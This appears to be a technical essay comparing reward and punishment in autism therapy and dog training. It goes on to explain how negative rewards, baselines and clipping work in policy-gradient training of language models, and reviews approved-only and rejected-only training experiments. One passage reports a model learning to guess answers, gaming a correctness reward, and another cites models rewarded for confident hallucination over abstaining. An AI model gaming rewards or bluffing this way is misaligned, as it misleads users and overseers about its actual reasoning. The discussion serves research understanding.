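Clinicians who treat severe problem behaviour, such as aggression in children with developmental disabilities, first try to find out what the person gains from it. A child may hit people because hitting gets a toy back, or bite because biting ends a lesson. In *functional communication training* (FCT), the therapist teaches the child to get the same thing by asking, with a phrase or a picture card. This is differential reinforcement if the therapist also stops rewarding the hitting.

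Whether the therapist stops rewarding the problem behaviour makes a large difference. Hagopian, Fisher and colleagues (1998), in *Effectiveness of Functional Communication Training With and Without Extinction and Punishment*, summarised the treatment of 21 inpatients. Eleven of them at some point received functional communication training without extinction, so hitting and asking earned the same thing. MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024), in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*, report that problem behaviour did not fall by 90% in any of these eleven cases, and rose by 17.4% on average. A child who already gets a toy by hitting gains nothing by asking for it instead.

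Hagopian and colleagues found that functional communication training (FCT) with extinction reduced problem behaviour by at least 90% in nearly half the applications. But the treatment lost some of its effect in about half the cases where therapists then made it more like ordinary life by asking more of the patient or delaying the reward longer. When therapists combined FCT with punishment, problem behaviour fell by at least 90% in every case.

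This is probably the best clinical result for punishment, but Hagopian and colleagues were summarising treatments, not assigning patients to them at random. The punishment also came on top of a reward for asking, so the result doesn't show what punishment would do alone.

Later clinicians have got good results with less punishment. *Functional communication training with and without alternative reinforcement and punishment* covers 58 more recent applications. It suggests that FCT works better when therapists also supply other rewards and signal to the patient when a request will be rewarded. In *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*, a recent case series, FCT with extinction produced clinically significant reductions in 32 of 38 applications, even after therapists had cut back the rewards. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*,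 go further, arguing that many behaviours once thought to need aversive treatment can change without it. Every treatment in the case series still included withholding the reward for the problem behaviour, so the successes are evidence against the need for punishment, but not evidence that reward works on its own.

Extinction isn't always possible. A therapist can't ignore a child who is badly hurting someone, and an adult who steps in may be giving the child the attention they wanted. MacNaul and colleagues therefore tried continuing to reward problem behaviour while giving a better reward for asking. They worked with four autistic children, aged two to ten, in the children's homes.

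Roberto, who was four, hit and kicked to get toys. At first, hitting earned him 20 seconds with an iPad, while saying "My turn please" earned five seconds with a ball. The researchers then made asking the better option in two ways. In one version, both acts earned the ball, but for 20 seconds if he asked and five if he hit. In the other, both earned five seconds, with the iPad for asking and the ball for hitting. His hitting fell to a low level in each version, and he asked more often. The other three children also improved in both of their versions. Every request earned a reward, so a child who always asked and never hit got the better reward each time.

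These were fairly mild cases. The researchers recruited the families through flyers, and one of the problem behaviours was pulling at clothing. Earlier results that MacNaul and colleagues review are more mixed. When Athens and Vollmer changed only one feature of the reward, such as its size or delay, the treatment failed for three of their participants. It generally worked best when the reward's quality, size and speed all favoured the alternative behaviour. In another experiment, improving only the reward's quality reduced problem behaviour in two of four children.

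Two studies tested the same idea on behaviour that gets a child out of work. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) rewarded five participants for complying with instructions, while problem behaviour could still earn them a break. A positive reinforcer for complying worked for all five, but a break for complying failed for three, perhaps because they could already get a break by misbehaving, without doing the work first. In Piazza, Fisher and colleagues (1997), two of three clients likewise became less destructive when complying earned them preferred items, even though destructive behaviour still got them a break.

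Reward for the alternative also has to continue. Parents can't hand over an iPad at every request, so therapists gradually reduce how often they reward requests. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, found that destructive behaviour returned in 19 of 25 cases when therapists did this, even though that behaviour was on extinction. Sometimes it occurred at a higher rate than before treatment. Estes saw a similar recovery in his rats when the shocks stopped.

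### Dogs that come when called and dogs that chase

The advice to use only rewards is most familiar from dog training, where the evidence appears mixed. Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving dog training methods*, count nine earlier comparisons of reward-based and aversive methods in dogs and horses. Five suggested that reward makes the trained behaviour more reliable, one suggested the opposite, and three found no difference. Two more detailed trials help to explain the disagreement.

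China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, followed 63 pet dogs with problems off the lead, mostly chasing livestock and other animals. Each dog had up to five days of training in one of three groups of 21. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers taught the first group using collars that can deliver an electric shock, and the same trainers taught the second group without shocks. Different trainers, who specialised in rewards, taught the third group and gave food about five times as often. The researchers then measured obedience to the two most common commands.

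| | Shock collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-focused trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed first "come" | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Obeyed first "sit" | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Never obeyed "come" | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Never obeyed "sit" | 4.4% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The reward-focused group was better at obeying the first time, but the groups did not differ reliably in outright disobedience. In a commentary with the same title, Sargisson and McLean (2021) point out that the reward-focused group also had different trainers, a different location and a different season, any of which might explain its advantage. Nobody measured how obedient the dogs were before training. Nobody tested chasing either, although most owners had come because their dogs chased animals. The dogs were usually on a lead, and within a metre of the trainer about 70% of the time.

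Cooper, Mills and China (2021), in *Response*, defend the trial as a realistic comparison of methods that professionals use. They add that owners in earlier reports were highly satisfied with all three approaches, and that the groups had retained their training equally well. Sargisson and McLean's objections about trainers and season don't affect the comparison between the first two groups, which had the same trainers in the same winter, and there the shocks made little difference. But both groups also got food and tugs on the lead, so this comparison tests the effect of adding a shock collar to mixed training, and it can't show what happens when a trainer gives up punishment entirely.

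Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tested training methods on dogs that reliably chased a fast-moving lure, a piece of plastic on a motorised line. Six dogs got a shock when they reached the lure, just after the trainer said "banana". Five others first learned, in a single session, that "banana" meant a treat. When they later ran at the lure, the trainer said the word and dropped food into a bowl back at the start. Six more had the same food training but began with the lure standing still.

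All the dogs trained with shocks stopped chasing within two sessions, and training continued until the fourth day. On the fifth day, without shocks or food, none of these dogs chased in three tests in the same arena, and four of the six also did not chase in a new place with a new lure. (The last figure comes from the trial's results, but the abstract reports that 67% of the dogs chased in this test.) Every food-trained dog failed every test. Three of those that began with a motionless lure learned to come back for the treat, but they ignored the word once the lure moved.

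In *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024) object that the food-trained dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. Johnson and Wynne's procedure supports this. Dogs earned food near the lure only by turning back, and the five dogs that started with the fast lure never did, so they never earned any there. Johnson and Wynne acknowledge that slower training might have worked better and that they didn't check how much the dogs valued the treats. They also removed two dogs from the shock group for needing more than the permitted 20 shocks, though they say including them would not have changed the conclusion.

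The shocked dogs were tested within days of training, but other research suggests the effect can last. New Zealand requires hunting dogs to undergo shock training before entering areas where kiwi live. Johnson and Wynne cite records of nearly 1,200 dogs, 89% of which needed only one shock in the first session to avoid a stuffed or frozen kiwi. Only 12.7% of a separate group of 55 dogs showed any interest in one a year later. Cooper and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the dogs also avoid live kiwi in the field. Azrin and Holz expected punishment to work when it was strong, immediate and consistent, as these shocks were.

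### Building a behaviour and stopping one

China and colleagues measured whether dogs obeyed commands, whereas Johnson and Wynne measured whether dogs refrained from chasing a lure. Reward did well in the first trial and badly in the second, partly because the two goals give a trainer different opportunities. A trainer can reward a dog only when it does the right thing or something close to it. A dog that comes when called three times out of four gives the trainer plenty to reward, but a dog that never turns away from a lure gives none. Punishment has the opposite pattern, because a dog that always chases gives the trainer a chance to use the shock on every run.

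This can't be the whole explanation, because Acker and O'Leary's pupils were on task half the time even when the teacher ignored them, so she had plenty of good behaviour to praise. But she had no way to stop them enjoying the time they spent off task. Their score also depended heavily on stopping misbehaviour, since one shout spoiled a ten-second interval even if the child worked well for the other nine seconds.

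It matters a good deal whether the unwanted act brings its own reward. If a therapist controls that reward, as with a toy that the child gets by hitting, the therapist can withhold it or offer more for asking. Roberto's hitting fell without punishment because asking got him the same kind of reward on better terms. A teacher has less control over classmates' laughter, and a dog trainer in a field has almost none over the pleasure of chasing sheep. Praise or a biscuit then has to be more rewarding than the laughter or the chase.

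Teaching an alternative helps because the trainer can then stop one behaviour partly by building another. A dog running back to its owner can't also be chasing a sheep. For this to work, the alternative has to be easy enough to perform when the temptation is strongest, and it has to earn something the learner wants at that moment. Johnson and Wynne suggest that a ball to chase might have competed with the lure better than food did, but they didn't try it.

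The researchers also considered switching off the lure whenever a dog reached it, but decided against this because they would have counted it as negative punishment and wanted to test food without it. The food-trained dogs could therefore enjoy the chase each time they ignored the trainer, much as Hagopian's patients could still get what they wanted by hitting when they had functional communication training without extinction. A trial that combined food for turning back with a lure that stopped would help to show whether the food failed because it was too weak a reward or because chasing was still rewarding.

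## What a negative reward means in policy-gradient training

Removing negative rewards from policy-gradient training may not change how the model is updated on average. Suppose a training run scores good answers +1 and bad ones −1. If an engineer adds 1 to every score, good answers earn 2 and bad ones earn 0, but on average each update to the model is exactly the same. The equivalent change in an experiment on a rat would replace every shock with nothing and every pellet with two, which would treat the animal very differently.

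### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that a model can give only three responses to a prompt. A and B are both correct, and each has a probability of 0.4. C is wrong and has a probability of 0.2. Each response has an adjustable number, its *logit*, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of A = e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B) + e^(logit of C))

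The division makes the three probabilities add up to one, so one response can become more likely only if others become less likely.

When the model samples a response, the policy gradient changes the sampled response's logit by the reward times (1 − its probability). It changes every other logit by the reward times (−that response's probability). If the model gives answer A and earns +1, the changes are +0.6 for A, −0.4 for B and −0.2 for C. (A real update also multiplies these numbers by a small step size.)

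The expected update is the average over everything the model might have sampled. For each response it comes to

expected change in logit = probability × (reward − average reward)

With rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C, the average reward is 0.8. The expected change is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.08 for A, the same for B, and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 for C.

Adding a constant to every reward changes the average by the same amount, so the constant cancels when the average is subtracted. Rewards of 11, 11 and 10 give the same expected update as rewards of 1, 1 and 0. So do rewards of −5, −5 and −6, even though every answer now earns a penalty. Multiplying the rewards by ten, to 10, 10 and 0, makes the expected update ten times as large in the same direction.

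A real model has billions of parameters that all its responses share, but the argument still holds. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the general proof. For a response y with probability π(y), the *score* ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the average score to the expected update, and the average score is zero:

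Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The constant can differ between prompts, but it cancels only if it is the same for every response to a given prompt. A bonus for each extra sentence varies between responses, so it would teach the model to give longer answers. The zero point can also matter in tasks with many steps, where a learner may be able to collect small approvals by repeating a loop of actions.

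Not every learning rule has this property. The simple model of the value learning task did worse when every outcome was one point lower, because its estimates started at zero. A policy gradient doesn't estimate each response's value, so it has no starting estimates for the shift to affect.

### The zero point of a reward model

In RLHF the rewards usually come from a reward model, whose scores also have no fixed zero point, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, r_A − r_B. Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons can't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's. A reward model might score every answer to a cooking question between 2 and 4, and every answer to a tax question between −3 and −1, and still predict the raters' choices perfectly. The negative scores would not mean that raters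 disliked the tax answers.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* points out that developers often subtract the batch's average reward from each response's reward, so the same response can have a positive or negative processed score depending on the other responses in the batch. The paper studies verifiable rewards partly for this reason. When right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the average always lies between the two, so subtracting it cannot make a right answer's reward negative.

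### When approval makes a response less likely

A constant added to every reward cancels out only on average, so a single update can still push the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 11, 11 and 10, and the model samples C, the wrong answer. C's logit rises by 10 × 0.8 = 8, and those of A and B each fall by 4. Over many samples, the slightly larger rewards for A and B would more than make up for this, but the training would be extremely noisy.

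To reduce this noise, developers subtract a reference value, the *baseline*, from the reward before the update. The result is the *advantage*. The update raises a response's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative. A common baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example of rejection sampling, four answers scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.425, so their advantages are +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. The update therefore lowers the second answer's probability, even though its reward of 0.3 was positive.

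A baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to, or it can change the expected update. A group average slightly breaks this rule because it includes each answer's own score. Averaging only the other answers' scores avoids this, and gives the first answer a baseline of 0.333 and an advantage of 0.367. Han and Hu show that the two versions differ only by a fixed factor, three-quarters for four answers, which developers can absorb into the step size.

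The sign of the advantage is therefore a better guide than the sign of the reward to whether a consequence reinforces or punishes. A thumbs-up worth one point works as a punishment if the model's other answers to the prompt average two. If every answer earns the same approval, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement* had to turn this kind of normalisation off when training only on approved or only on rejected responses, because all the remaining rewards were identical.

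### Scoring "I don't know"

A negative reward can seem essential when a model should sometimes decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so below that level abstaining has the higher expected reward.

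Adding 3 to each score removes the negative numbers without changing the threshold. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering then scores 4p on average and abstaining always scores 3, so answering is still better only when p is above 75%.

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | above 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | above 75% |
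| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | above 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |

The third row is the second divided by four, which changes the size of the updates but not the threshold. The last row also has no negative numbers, but it rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining. The gaps between the three scores set the threshold, and an engineer can widen the gap between abstaining and being wrong by giving credit for abstaining or penalizing wrong answers.

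The first row also shows that a reward of zero can make a response more or less likely. Suppose the model says "I don't know" on half its attempts at a question, and its answers are right 60% of the time. Answering earns −0.6 on average, so the average over all attempts is −0.3. "I don't know" earns 0.3 more than that, so it becomes more likely. On an easier question, where the model still abstains half the time but 90% of its answers are right, answering earns +0.6 on average. The overall average is then +0.3, so "I don't know" becomes less likely.

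Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Most tests of language models use the scoring in the table's last row. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for correct answers and none for admitting uncertainty. Under such scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

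"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The paper notes that some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, and that giving partial credit for abstaining is equivalent.

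This is mainly an argument about tests, so it applies to training to the extent that developers optimise models for those tests or use similar rewards. Kalai and colleagues also trace many hallucinations to the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they cite evidence that RLHF has reduced some kinds, such as common misconceptions. But human raters can introduce a similar problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. If a convincing wrong answer earns 0.5 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model gets more reward for giving that answer than for abstaining, even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

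Confident errors remain common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most errors contained no hedge, and hedging was only a weak sign of error. These figures fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation, but they don't establish that scoring is the cause.

### Approving right answers or rejecting wrong ones

Approved-only and rejected-only training have the same expected update, even though they use different responses. Approved-only training amounts to rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C, and rejected-only training to rewards of 0 for A and B and −1 for C. These rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the expected update.

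| Sampled response | Probability | Approved-only: change to A, B, C | Rejected-only: change to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.6, −0.4, −0.2 | none |
| B | 0.4 | −0.4, +0.6, −0.2 | none |
| C | 0.2 | none | +0.4, +0.4, −0.8 |
| **Average** | | **+0.08, +0.08, −0.16** | **+0.08, +0.08, −0.16** |

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give the general form for rewards that depend only on whether a response is correct. Let p be the probability of a correct response and q = 1 − p the probability of a wrong one, and let ∇_S and ∇_F be the average scores of the correct and wrong responses. The overall average score is zero, so p∇_S + q∇_F = 0, and therefore

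p∇_S = −q∇_F

The left side is the expected update from approving every correct response, and the right side is the expected update from rejecting every wrong one.

The same holds for any mixture. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement* proposes a method that cuts the reward for correct responses to a tenth of the penalty for wrong ones. Its expected update points in the same direction as one with equal weights but is smaller, at 1.1 times the approved-only update instead of twice. If the method trains a better model, the reason must be the step size or something the expected update leaves out.

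The equality also affects the argument that punishment is uninformative because it doesn't tell the learner what to do instead. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely responses and only one is right. Approving the right response raises its logit by 0.99, while rejecting a wrong one raises the right response's logit by 0.01. A single approval therefore has 99 times the effect of a single rejection, much as in Thorndike's guessing experiments. But the model initially samples wrong responses 99 times as often, so approval and rejection each raise the right response's logit by an average of 0.0099 per attempt.

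The equality holds only if the responses come from the current policy, the update is the plain policy gradient, and the average is over every response the model could have sampled. Actual training runs depart from all three conditions to some degree.

### What sampling noise changes

A training run uses a limited number of samples, and each update changes the policy that generates the next ones. With a step size of 1, far larger than in practice, approving A once would raise its probability from 40% to 63% and lower B's from 40% to 23%, although B is just as correct. Rejecting C once would lower C's probability from 20% to 7% and raise A's and B's to about 46% each.

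Each update starts from the policy the last one produced. After A is approved, the expected update changes from +0.08 for both correct responses to about +0.09 for A and +0.03 for B, because the model now samples A more often. A's early chance lead therefore tends to grow. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes the same mechanism in classification tasks, where an update that is right on average can still unbalance the policy, and later expected updates then depend on the new policy.

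The choice of baseline affects how easily this happens. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared a low and a high baseline that produced equally noisy updates. With the low baseline, most advantages are positive, so most actions the learner tries become more likely, even poor ones. The paper calls this "committal" behaviour. With the high baseline, most actions it tries become less likely, so the learner keeps trying alternatives.

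In one test, a learner chose repeatedly between an option worth 1 point and an option worth 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline made the options worth 2 and 1, so every choice earned approval. As the step size increased, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse option. On a harder problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the low baseline got stuck on the second-best option, while all fifteen with the high baseline reached the best.

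These results come mostly from the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes much larger changes when the learner samples an unlikely option. The ordinary policy gradient is less prone to the problem, and Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for it in the two-option case. Still, a reward scale that gives every option some approval can fix the learner's first habits in place, so it isn't automatically the gentle or safe choice.

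### Normalisation, optimisers and clipping

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The size of a penalty therefore has no effect when a group contains only two different scores. If two of eight answers are right and the rest are wrong, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −3. Raising the penalty for errors to encourage abstention therefore does nothing on a prompt unless at least one of the sampled answers abstains.

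Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises, which in the plain method is the average success rate. Decugis and colleagues show that GRPO in effect gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, where the rewards vary least. Compared with the plain method, a prompt with a 2% success rate gains about 3.6 times as much weight as one with a 50% success rate.

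The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, can also make approval and rejection differ in their effects. At each position in a text, a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them absurd in context. Approving a sampled token lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability, and rejecting the sampled token raises the other logits in the same proportion. The change is negligible for an absurd token. But Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny gradient that always has the same sign can produce a full-sized step.

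If approvals and rejections balance, these pushes cancel. If rejections dominate, Adam raises the never-sampled tokens by roughly equal amounts, which Decugis and colleagues compare to training the model on tokens it never produces. If approvals dominate, Adam lowers all of these tokens. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that training only on approved outputs quickly makes a model's output less varied, and this lowering is one possible reason.

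In practice, the responses rarely come from exactly the current policy. Han and Hu explain that developers usually run separate software for generating responses and for updating the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Developers also reuse responses for several updates, and the policy changes with each one. They can correct for these differences by multiplying each update by the *importance ratio*, the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. With the exact ratio, the constant still cancels. But as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes, raw ratios can make training unstable when the policies diverge, so modern methods often clip them.

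Clipping breaks the symmetry. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) stops pushing an approved response up once its probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%, and stops pushing a rejected one down once it has fallen by the same fraction. Suppose that, since the model generated the data, A and B have risen from 0.4 to 0.45 and C has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. C has halved, so rejecting it has no further effect. A and B have risen by only 12.5%, so approving them continues to push C down, by 0.09 on average. Adding a constant to every reward would now change the expected update. (PPO applies the rule to each token, so this example treats a response as a single token.)

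### Training on a fixed set of responses

The equality fails most when developers collect responses once and never correct for how the model has changed since. Suppose the raters judged a large set of responses from the original model, of which 40% were A, 40% were B and 20% were C. The table gives the expected fall in C's logit at three points in training.

| Current probability of C | Fresh responses, either method | Fixed data, approved-only | Fixed data, rejected-only |
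|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

All the methods push the model in the same direction at the start, when the data still match the policy. With fresh responses, the push against C weakens as the model produces C less often. Training only on the approved responses in a fixed dataset, a form of filtering called filtered fine-tuning that includes rejection sampling, also slows down. It stops changing the model when the model gives A and B half the time each, as in the approved data.

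Rejected-only training has no such stopping point, because C makes up a fifth of the data however rarely the model now produces it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective has no upper limit, because making a rejected response less likely always increases it. In a real model, the same parameters produce good and bad responses, so endlessly lowering the probability of the bad ones eventually ruins the good ones too.

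On fixed data, the zero point of the reward scale therefore matters a great deal. Le Roux and colleagues show that a negative baseline pulls the policy towards the old data and a positive one pushes it away. If rewards are +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 turns them into 2 and 0, so the rejected responses no longer affect the update. A baseline of −0.5 turns them into 1.5 and −0.5, which gives a half-approved dataset the same balance as one with three approved responses for every rejected one and no baseline. With fresh responses from the current policy, neither baseline would change the expected update.

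Removing the rejected responses makes training stable, but it also discards what the model could learn from them and keeps the model closer to the old data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) suggests that another policy's failures may not be particularly worth learning from, which is a reason to weaken their influence. Le Roux and colleagues instead keep the rejected responses and multiply each one's push by its importance ratio, capped at 1. When C has fallen from 0.2 to 0.01, its ratio is 0.05, so the push drops from 0.20 to 0.01, the same as with fresh responses.

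## Experiments that train only on approved or only on rejected responses

In theory, training only on approved responses has the same average effect on a model as training only on rejected ones. Actual training runs depart from the theory's conditions, so the resulting models could still differ a great deal. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training copies of the same model each way.

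### Rejecting wrong answers in mathematics

The best-known experiment is in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues. They trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program scored a solution +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. One copy of each model learned only from the correct solutions, another only from the wrong ones, and further copies from both, using PPO or GRPO.

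Zhu and colleagues measured the results with *Pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they generated n solutions to each problem (256 for the larger model and 64 for the smaller), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k solutions drawn from the n would include a correct one:

Pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

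C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. If one of four solutions is correct, Pass@2 for that problem is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, whereas Pass@k at large k depends more on how varied the attempts are. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time scores 30% at Pass@1 but 94% at Pass@8.

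They also tracked *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@8 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
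| Before training | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Approved-only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Rejected-only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

Approved-only training made the first attempt more accurate, but further attempts added little. On MATH, the model did worse than before training once it had four attempts. Rejected-only training came within a point of PPO and GRPO at Pass@1 and lost no accuracy at Pass@256, although it never directly rewarded a correct solution. The results on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are less certain because it has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

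Entropy fell quickly under approved-only training and stayed close to its original level under rejected-only training. PPO and GRPO came in between.

The result was more striking for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its "thinking" mode switched off. With that mode on, the model reasons at length before answering and gets 94.5% on MATH at Pass@1. Rejected-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0% at Pass@1 and 98.0% at Pass@64, against 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Approved-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered Pass@k on two of the three tests. The model could already solve these problems in thinking mode, so the rejections probably brought out an existing ability rather than creating one.

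Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of training changes token probabilities. Approval also lowers the probability of alternatives that would have led to a correct answer. When a token is rejected, most of the probability it loses goes to other tokens that were already likely. Rejection also lowers a token's probability less as that probability approaches 1. This protects the ordinary words and sound algebra that also appear in wrong solutions, because the model writes them with near certainty. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, rejected-only training no longer changes its answers to that problem.

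That protection doesn't last, however. Zhu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline when they continued rejected-only training for hundreds of steps. Their mixed method, which gives correct solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, avoided this decline. It also matched PPO's 76.6% at Pass@1 on MATH and still reached 96.7% at Pass@256.

### Other models, worse results

In December 2025, Xinyu Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both approved and rejected responses.

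Training only on approved or only on rejected responses raised the training reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a mathematics model, but by less than training on both. Training on either kind alone worsened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's solutions.

The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed differently under each method. Under approved-only training, its reward fell sharply and then recovered because the model had learned to guess answers without working them out, and a correct guess earns the same approval as a full solution. Under rejected-only training, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model ended up producing garbled text. Training kept lowering the probability of likely tokens, and with no approved responses to reinforce, more and more of that probability went to irrelevant tokens.

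Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in each new response had appeared in earlier correct responses, and how many had never appeared before. Approved-only training produced the most repeated sequences, rejected-only training produced the most new ones, and DAPO fell in between. Responses became shorter under approved-only training and longer under rejected-only training.

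The harm to the distilled model may have more to do with the set-up than with rejection itself, because another group trained the same model and found no such damage. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, report these accuracies on two mathematics contests and on four tests outside the training domain:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of four other tests |
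|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Both kinds | 54.4% | 84.9% | 64.7% |
| Rejected-only | 54.9% | 85.1% | 64.7% |
| Approved-only | 49.2% | 80.0% | 61.3% |

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the methods differ in how they treat prompts for which every answer is wrong. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages before discarding the correct answers, so the advantages for these prompts were all zero and the prompts had no effect on training. In Zhu and colleagues' version, which Tang and colleagues say they followed, each wrong answer still counts as −1, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

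Mu and colleagues also tried training a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on only rejected responses before introducing approved ones. Standard three-stage training gave an average score of 47.5% on ten tests, four of which had distracting material added to the prompt. Training on only rejected responses in all three stages gave 49.0%, and training on only rejected responses in the first two stages and both kinds in the last gave 49.6%.

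### When right answers are rare

Most of these models were already good at mathematics before training. In August 2025, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested in *Mirage or Method?* whether this was why training only on rejected responses worked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles that both models almost always got wrong.

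| | Before training | Both kinds | Approved-only | Rejected-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, logic (SynLogic) | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama, logic (SynLogic) | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Training only on rejected responses did not improve Llama's performance on the logic puzzles, while training only on approved responses produced more than half the gain of standard training. Wu and colleagues also class Llama as weak in mathematics, but rejected-only training did slightly better than approved-only training in that subject. However, Llama could already solve a third of the mathematics problems before this training, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the logic puzzles.

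Another possible explanation for Qwen's success in mathematics is that it had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time. But memorisation can't explain all the gains from rejected-only training, which also raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on a separate set of puzzles about newly invented operations. Llama showed no sign of having memorised those puzzles.

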